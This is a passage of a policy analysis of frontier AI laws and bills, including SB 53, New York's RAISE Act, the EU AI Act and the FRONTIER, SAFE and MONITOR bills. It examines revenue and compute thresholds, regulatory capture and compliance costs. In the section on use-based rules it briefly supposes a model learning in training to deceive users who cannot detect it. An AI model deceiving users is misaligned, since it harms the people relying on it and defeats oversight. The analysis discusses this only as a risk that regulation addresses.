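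Companies also create dangers that no test of a single model would find. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models that are far more capable together than any one of them is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate the drug itself.

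Legal duties shouldn't depend only on a company finding something dangerous. If a discovery triggers expensive duties, the company has a reason not to look. Under a spending test, the duties apply whatever the company's researchers find.

### Amodei's comparison with aviation

By June 2026, Amodei wanted more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He proposed something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds, and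 with protections against political favouritism that the essay does not describe.

Amodei's reason for going further was that the risks had become visible. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had revealed serious dangers to cybersecurity. Anthropic was describing its own product, and it would benefit if people thought that product was powerful. But Amodei also gave an argument for caution that critics could use. He wrote that Anthropic had learned from its voluntary safety policy that requirements fixed too early could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort while mattering very little. A large company can survive such waste more easily than a challenger can.

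The comparison with aviation supports testing better than it supports tiers. Regulators certify an airliner because of what it could do to its passengers, and a small manufacturer has to pass the tests too. If lawmakers followed the analogy strictly, a challenger that trained a very large model would need the same certificate as Anthropic, with less revenue to pay for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with banks better supports duties that vary with the company.

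Kahn defends regulation with the example of San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food and labour rules that large chains probably find easier to follow. But opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so the city would still have competition if paperwork closed a few restaurants. His other example, the car industry, is closer to AI. It is more concentrated than the restaurant business, and Kahn argues that regulation is not the main reason.

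### Amodei's reply to Gavin Baker

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had told him Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied at length on X to the broader charge that Anthropic wanted regulation to concentrate power, but he did not directly address the story, as Sacks later pointed out.

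Amodei rejected the choice between distributing AI widely and using regulation to concentrate it in a few hands. In his view, Silicon Valley tends to equate regulation with capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple because the effect of regulation depends on the rules. He argued that fair procedures can also spread power, much as formal courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

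He then claimed that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and gave these examples:

- SB 53 has its $500 million exemption, and SB 1047, about which Anthropic was ambivalent, had one with a lower limit, to which Anthropic objected.
- The testing that Anthropic had recommended to the White House and to CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards, would be more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind them.
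- Anthropic's preferred version of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" would slow the very best models without holding back developers who were catching up. He said this would hurt the leading companies' business and help challengers, including those with open-weight models.

Amodei added that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because better models require more computation. Open-weight models help a little, but whoever owns the most chips still has the advantage. He thought good rules could reduce the dangers, restrain the leading companies and leave room for open-weight models at the same time. He supported what he had heard of the Trump administration's plan to test frontier models, and open-weight models close to the frontier, before release. He also supported an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.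 He noted that six months earlier, most of the industry had been asking Washington to override state laws without offering a federal alternative.

This answers the capture charge better than declaring good intentions would, because other people can check it against the text of the laws. If the proposals work as he describes, they raise costs more for the leaders than for the companies behind them, whereas rules meant to entrench the leaders would do the opposite. But Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions really spare them, and recommends looking at what happens to companies in practice.

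The pacing proposal helps challengers only while they are behind the frontier, which Amodei does not mention. A challenger may move as fast as it likes until it reaches the frontier, and then the same limits on pace apply to it. It can catch up with Anthropic but will find it hard to overtake, and being overtaken is what an incumbent has most reason to fear. The proposal would still cost Anthropic sales, so this does not show a hidden motive.

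### Small developers and imperfect measures

A small developer can also do great harm. Bradford discusses law professor Richard Pierce's argument that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the problems that regulation tries to prevent, even without exemptions. Bradford replies that some exemption is still efficient, because the benefit of regulating a firm approaches zero as the firm's size does, while the fixed cost stays the same. That reply works for most industries, but it is weak for AI if one cheap model could cause a catastrophe. Kaplow adds that small firms often cannot pay for the damage they do, which makes lawsuits a poor substitute for regulation.

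Systems far from the frontier can already be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who used a specialised drug-discovery program to look for poisons. It generated more than 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. The frontier rules that Anderljung and colleagues propose would not have covered this program, and they recommend targeted laws for such systems.

The harder case is a general-purpose model that becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that for dangerous models behind the frontier "we do not have any very good answer". Restricting who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models, and argue that the leading companies would still create risks of their own. Their reply seems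 right, but it is only a partial answer. A law covering only the largest developers is incomplete, which is a reason not to exempt everyone else completely rather than a reason to excuse the largest. A legislature could give small developers a light duty, such as reporting serious incidents.

A related objection is that every available measure of size is a poor proxy for danger. A clever team might build a dangerous model for much less than a larger company spends on a harmless one. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law uses proxies all the time, and that spending will stay useful as a measure for longer than compute because companies change more slowly than training methods do. An unnecessary audit would also hardly trouble a company with a billion-dollar budget, whereas missing a dangerous developer could do enormous harm. Raising the threshold to protect challengers makes that second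 mistake more likely.

### Should the law regulate uses instead?

Many critics would rather regulate what people do with AI. Developers could then experiment freely, and the law would apply where harm occurs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some dangers arise before anybody uses a model. If a model learns to deceive people in training, its users will probably be unable to tell, and they may be the victims. Use-based rules can also burden far more businesses. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and much else. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

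HB 1709 shows that use-based rules can be more burdensome than their supporters promise, but it is an easy example to criticize. A narrow ban on using AI for a particular kind of fraud would have none of those problems. The argument about deception is stronger, because no rule for users can fix a defect that users can't see. Use-based rules and duties for developers address different dangers, so a legislature could sensibly adopt both, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on uses may be necessary.

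### A small circle around the regulator

If a regulator supervises only five to ten companies, its staff will get to know them very well. The staff will learn about AI largely from the companies' engineers and may come to see problems as those engineers do. Competitors below the threshold will have fewer meetings with the regulator, even though the regulator may be writing the rules that will one day apply to them.

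Defenders can reply that regulating only a few firms also makes supervision easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that governments have few AI experts, and that spreading them over thousands of firms would leave nobody able to challenge the leading developers. Amodei's comparison with courts suggests that published standards and fair procedures would be another safeguard, because they leave less room for favours. Anderljung and colleagues proposed remedies, including advice from universities and civil society, that would give the regulator other sources of expertise.

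None of this removes the problem, because the exemption that makes tiers attractive also causes it. Raising the threshold spares more challengers but leaves the regulator with fewer companies to learn from. A law could at least require the regulator to consult developers below the threshold before it changes the rules, so that it doesn't hear only from the companies it supervises.

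## Whom do the laws and bills cover, and what does compliance cost?

The audit and its price in the earlier examples were invented. Real prices are hard to find, but the rules are public. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed rules for frontier developers, and members of Congress had proposed three serious bills. The laws mostly require companies to publish what they do about severe risks. The bills would go further and let the American government stop a dangerous model.

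American federal law requires none of this yet. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

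### The rules side by side

All three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In a safety framework, a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus forming around such frameworks, even though the political mood has turned against regulation since 2023. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual audit, starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

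Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined her. The thresholds in the table come from the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the revision may change them.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Main duties | Outside check | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
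|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties if revenue also exceeds $500m a year | Report on each new model; report serious incidents; larger developers publish and follow a framework | None required | Up to $1m per violation, for larger developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Main duties above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500m a year | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None required | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
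| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Framework, transparency, incident reports, annual audit | Independent auditor from 2028 | — | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; no revenue test | Notify regulator; test model; reduce risks; secure model; report incidents | EU's AI Office may test the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
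| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and, over 36 months, revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn; top tier at $5bn and $10bn | Framework, incident reports, annual audit; top tier also undergoes an assessment | Independent auditor; licensed assessor for top tier | Civil or criminal | Introduced July; revised version in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Framework, incident reports, government safety standards, tests before use | Government evaluators inside companies | Civil | Discussion draft |
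| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Obtain approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Government can refuse release | Introduced 3 December |

The dash means that Illinois's penalty is left open, not that there is none. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues focuses on what SAFE and MONITOR would let the government do and gives no thresholds for either. The missing thresholds matter for the capture argument because a licence that only five companies need is very different from one that fifty need.

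None of the three bills, in their latest form, would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act contained a three-year pre-emption clause for state laws on how companies develop models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the July bill would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If Congress sets only a minimum, a company could have to comply with federal, California, New York, Illinois and EU rules at once. It could probably write one framework for all of them, but it would still need people who know which regulator requires a report within 72 hours and which within 15 days, and this is easier for a company with a large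 legal department.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft that nobody has introduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so versions of these bills have a better chance next year than the January deadline suggests.

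### What a disclosure law requires

Suppose a California developer with $1 billion in annual revenue has just trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, review the framework every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators.

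The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model, giving the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarising the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. If somebody is injured because the company lost control of a model, the company must report the incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

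Most of these costs are fixed. Lawyers and safety researchers need about as long to write a framework at a $1 billion company as at a $50 billion one, and setting up a whistleblower channel also takes about as long at either. Assessment costs grow with the number of models a company releases, and incident reporting costs grow with the number of incidents. The law lets a company sell a model the same day it publishes its report, so the delay term in the earlier formula is close to zero.

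SB 53 also lets each company decide how much risk is too much. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a lax one, as long as the framework covers the required subjects. A company that wants to keep its costs down can therefore promise less. New York's law, as amended, follows California's closely. It differs mainly in its 72-hour deadline, its higher penalty for repeat violations and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

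The European Union requires more than disclosure. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It doesn't need approval before release, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model.

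Under the European law, developers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, while anyone releasing a new model must comply at once. This resembles the lighter treatment of old power stations that made Yandle suspicious. The advantage is small here, because a leading developer replaces its models within months and has to meet the duties for each new one.

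### Does SB 53 exempt companies below $500 million?

Amodei defended Anthropic in October 2025 by saying that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but the exemption is only partial. The statute defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, but several apply to every frontier developer.

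A startup with $20 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold must therefore:

- publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, without the summary of catastrophic risk that a larger company has to include
- report critical safety incidents to the state on the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models
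- tell employees who work on safety about their rights, and not punish or gag them for reporting serious dangers.

A smaller developer doesn't need a published framework, quarterly summaries or an anonymous reporting channel. The $1 million civil penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to fine a smaller developer that broke the law by failing to publish its report.

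Amodei was wrong if he meant that the law exempts smaller companies entirely, though it does exempt them from nearly every requirement that costs money. The short report lists the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, and the terms of use. A competent employee could write it in a day, and most developers already publish this information because customers want it.

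The compute threshold protects startups far more than the revenue exemption does. Suppose a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, which is reasonable for the chips that developers used when the law passed. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would then take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours,

at a cost of roughly $140 million. A startup that can't raise that kind of money owes nothing at all under SB 53. The exemption that Anthropic proposed makes a difference only to companies that spend as much as a frontier developer but don't yet earn like one. Very few companies are in that position, though they are also the ones most likely to challenge Anthropic.

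### What an audit adds

Under a disclosure law, outsiders mostly have to trust a company's claim that it follows its framework, whereas an audit law requires the company to pay someone to check. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes two kinds of check and describes them in more detail than any of the other bills.

Every large frontier developer (one above the $50 million and $1 billion thresholds) must hire an independent third party each year to audit whether it complied with its own framework. The company has a year from enactment to arrange the first audit, or 90 days if it crosses the thresholds later. Ninety days is a short time for a growing company to find an auditor with experience of frontier safety, but the thresholds are measured over three years, so the company should know in advance that it will cross them.

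A licensed organisation also assesses very large frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The assessor judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, which is much harder than judging whether the company followed them. To meet the bill's standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

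This design is harsher on the leading companies than an ordinary audit requirement would be. A company can keep a compliance audit cheap by promising little in its framework, but it has less control over an assessment of whether those promises are adequate. Under the July text, only companies in the top tier face the risk that an assessor will demand new safeguards, which can easily cost more than the assessment itself.

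The costs of both checks are mostly fixed. A developer with ten models needs more auditing than a developer with two, but not five times more, because the auditor learns the company's procedures only once. Incident reporting would grow faster. California counts the theft of a model or a loss of control over one as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured, whereas the July text counts both even if nobody is hurt. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised bill would widen incident reporting further and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Those audits would mainly affect companies whose models can do this.

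The July text does not make a release depend on the audit, so the audit would not delay it. The government would need a separate power to do that. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Most covered companies would presumably never receive such an order, so they would pay for the audit but lose no sales.

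### What a licence adds

Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, a company may not release an advanced model until the government approves it, so even safe models have to wait. The FRONTIER Act instead lets a company release a model unless the government stops it. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

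The SAFE AI Act comes close to a licensing system. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, partly because the federal testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models gain capability. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would begin almost at once, but most other duties would start only after 18 months.

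Testing before internal use could slow down AI companies' research as well as their business. They use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and that work would be delayed if they had to wait for an evaluator first. A challenger below the threshold wouldn't have to wait, so it could use that time to catch up. For a challenger above the threshold, the effect would depend on whether evaluators get to its model as quickly as they get to Anthropic's.

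If testers fall behind, companies may have to queue for pre-release testing, and a law would need rules about who goes first. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint for such testing, warned that a requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. SAFE relies on government testing, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private organisations.

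Even a short wait would cost the leader more than an audit. Return to the $50 billion developer and the $1 billion developer, and keep the earlier assumptions that a new model brings in 20 per cent of annual revenue and that half of each lost dollar of sales would have been profit. Each day of delay costs the leader

$50 billion × 20% / 365 × 0.5 ≈ $13.7 million

in profit, so it loses more from an 18-hour delay than from a $10 million audit. The smaller developer loses about $274,000 a day and would have to wait for more than a month before the delay cost it as much as the audit. A large developer that wanted to burden its rivals cheaply would therefore ask for audits and try hard to avoid licences. A licensing law would suit it only if it expected to get its own licences faster than its rivals did.

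Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license small AI companies as well as large ones. Companies worth $1 billion or more would have to seek permission from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would have to seek a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework, not an introduced bill, and that it doesn't define "AI company". A ten-person startup might need a charter before it could open. Of all the proposals in Washington, this one most resembles Stigler's airline board, because companies would need official permission to enter the market. But it would also forbid companies to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, which would hurt several of the biggest incumbents, so it's very unlikely that they wrote it.

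### Which companies do the rules cover today?

Under SB 53, each company has to work out for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ FLOP. There is no official list, and companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can only infer who is covered. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most likely to be in California's upper tier, and New York's tests would cover the same companies. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to have systemic risk.

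Estimates for the federal proposals are similar. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would have faced twice-yearly audits under the June draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's count of roughly five developers is consistent with that list and matches the low end of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range of five to ten.

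The European threshold is ten times lower and reaches further down the market. The rule of thumb from the start of this reference shows the difference for two well-known models whose developers did publish the necessary numbers. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is well above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released that December, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below both thresholds, so neither law's frontier rules would have covered V3, even though it was one of the most serious challenges any smaller developer had made to the American leaders.

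The revenue tests include affiliates' revenue, so Google DeepMind could not qualify as a small developer by reporting little revenue of its own. They don't count money raised from investors, which favors well-funded independent companies. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product to sell. If it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, California would impose only the lighter duties on it.

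The July FRONTIER Act has the same gap even though it measures spending, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. A company with no sales could therefore spend $5 billion on AI without needing a framework or an annual audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending-only test would cover that company. So would Anthropic's proposal, which requires a company to meet only one of two such tests, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The drafters may have wanted to protect startups, but their rule also exempts some of the best-funded ones.

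Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill about shutting models down, covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing and, as Broadband Breakfast describes the bill, the operator earned at least $500 million from that particular system in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill might not cover even OpenAI's latest model until it had been on sale for some time. That would be lenient towards the most dangerous systems, and it would give challengers no advantage over incumbents.

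The American rules should have little effect on most other businesses. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies that only use AI tools built by others would face the lightest requirements, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The law would affect a hospital that buys a model, or a startup that builds an app on one, mainly if the developer raised its prices or released its models later.

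### What would compliance cost?

The best-known official cost estimates are for products such as software that sorts job applications, not frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act estimated that the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies found that a company without a quality-management system might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The EU added rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk only later, when it "scrambled", as CSIS puts it, to deal with generative AI.

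When the fiscal staff of an American state legislature analyse a bill, they mainly estimate what it will cost the state, for example in salaries for the office that receives incident reports. They generally leave out what companies would spend on lawyers and auditors to comply, because that money doesn't come from the state budget.

The only compliance estimate for a frontier law is weak. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation, used several language models to estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with various AI bills. The estimates for an early version of New York's RAISE Act ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year afterwards. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year figure comes to $562,000, or about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold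 and about 0.001 per cent for one with $50 billion.

The comparison supports both sides a little. As the theory of fixed costs predicts, the smaller company spends a much larger share of its revenue on compliance, about a hundred times the larger company's share, but that is still only about 0.1 per cent. Even if the language models' guesses were ten times too low, it would spend about 1 per cent. However, the guesses probably leave out much of the expense of testing, and New York has since amended the law.

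Nobody independent appears to have published a price for a full audit under Illinois's law or the three federal bills. But the $10 million audit from the earlier example can be compared with the finances of developers at the bottom of each FRONTIER Act tier. A developer that has just entered the lower tier has had $50 million in revenue and spent $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $17 million and $333 million a year. The audit would equal 60 per cent of its annual revenue and 3 per cent of its annual AI spending. A developer at the bottom of the upper tier has about $1.7 billion in revenue and spends $3.3 billion on AI a year, so the same audit would equal 0.6 per cent of its revenue and 0.3 per cent of its AI spending.

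The spending figure is the better guide to what the lower-tier developer can afford, since the company is plainly living on its investors' money. An audit is unlikely to close a company that spends $333 million a year on AI, but it could slow the company down. $10 million would pay for 20 researchers at $500,000 each, and doing without them may hurt a challenger more than it would hurt Google.

Training costs also show that, at present thresholds, audits are compulsory only for rich developers. The audit would add about 7 per cent to the price of the $140 million training run at California's threshold. It would have cost almost twice as much as the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, for which the company put the computing cost at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Critics worry about this sort of burden, but it would arise only if a law covered models as small as V3.

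A fair estimate would also leave out the cost of what a company already does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral. For a company that kept the promise, SB 53's largest duty adds mainly the cost of legal review and the risk of a penalty. The September accord may similarly reduce what a later law requiring audits would add. If the leaders already have to hire outside auditors for the White House, such a law would cost them little extra, while a challenger that hadn't signed would have to pay the full cost. Voluntary promises by the leaders can therefore slightly increase their advantage over challengers under a later law, whatever their reason for making them.

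Penalties also matter, because a company may decide that breaking a rule is cheaper than obeying it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, although bad publicity may cost it more. The European Union's maximum is the higher of 3 per cent of turnover and €15 million, so the same company could in theory owe $1.5 billion. The €15 million figure makes the maximum proportionally higher for small firms. For a developer with €20 million in turnover, it is 75 per cent of a year's sales, though the Commission would be unlikely to fine it that much because fines must be proportionate. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day.

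Congress may never get an official estimate of what its bills would cost developers. The Congressional Budget Office normally analyses a bill after a committee approves it, and no committee had approved any of the three by early December. Even for an approved bill, the office must estimate the cost to private companies only if the total exceeds a legal threshold of roughly $200 million a year. If five developers each paid $10 million for an audit, the total would be $50 million. The office could report that the cost was below the threshold without estimating the smallest developer's share.

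## Will thresholds that spare small firms today spare them later?

On 17 October 2026, a day after Politico revealed that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft federal bill, David Sacks asked on X whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he estimated that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and warned that the cost to smaller developers could give better-funded laboratories an edge.

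He objects that if the threshold stays fixed while the industry grows, a law that covers five companies today could cover fifty in a few years without anyone amending it.

### The money test in Anthropic's proposal

The rules proposed in Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that exceeded the compute threshold but neither financial threshold would be exempt.

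The October draft very probably keeps this test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and dislikes the draft, also said it closely matches the framework. But this is still an inference, and Baker Botts, in its summary of the draft, attributes the money test to the framework, not the bill.

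If the threshold is $500 million in revenue, Sacks's prediction is much too broad for startups, because most will never earn that much. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching that figure. WIRED disagreed, since competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars in capital and a handful of promising startups could plausibly get there. WIRED's argument is stronger. If the $20 million developer from the earlier examples tripled its sales every year, it would have $540 million in revenue after three years. A $10 million audit would then cost it 1.9 per cent of revenue, which is annoying but affordable.

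The spending threshold could eventually apply to companies with few employees. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, argued in August that a group of 20 people can now put $1 billion to good use, according to 凤凰网's *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026). Twenty years ago, he said, a startup that size would have run out of things to buy, and ten years ago it would have hired engineers until they got in each other's way. He was talking about competition, not regulation, but if he is right, a company with 20 employees and no sales could have the same duties as Google. That company would be small only in headcount, since a company that can spend $1 billion in a year can pay for an audit.

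Established companies are the most likely to become covered. As it gets easier to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more large software companies may train a model of that size for their own products, and many of them already earn or spend enough to meet the money test. Sacks could therefore turn out to be right about the companies that earn much of Silicon Valley's revenue, though not about most companies there.

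The money test does not address his other complaint. In September he objected to evaluators policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier", according to Townhall. A company could spend $1 billion a year and still be well behind Anthropic, and the framework would give it few concessions. Every covered developer must publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme, although the security may be scaled to the damage a theft could do. Amodei said in August that Anthropic had recommended more rigorous testing for frontier models than for those behind them, but the framework has no separate tier for companies behind the frontier.

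### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. More companies cross it as computing gets cheaper or budgets grow, and dangerous models can fall below it as engineers learn to get the same capability from less computing.

The chip prices used earlier put a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $140 million, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. Many startups raise more than that in an early funding round. But computing does not always get cheaper. Westenberg notes in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon raised its price for reserving an H100, a widely used AI chip, from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October. At that price, the 10²⁵ run would cost about $41 million. For the moment, companies are crossing the threshold because they have more money, while chips are getting more expensive.

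By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, several of them from the same few developers. The number must be well above that now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, with more models added each year than the year before. These figures support Sacks's view that the compute threshold alone will soon stop identifying the frontier.

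The second effect works in the opposite direction. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a little less than a threefold fall each year. If the fall is threefold, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

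in three years. A model that now exceeds California's threshold would by then have an equal that falls below even the European one. The estimate is uncertain, with a range for the halving time of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the slow end, the same capability would still take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, and at the fast end only about 7 × 10²³.

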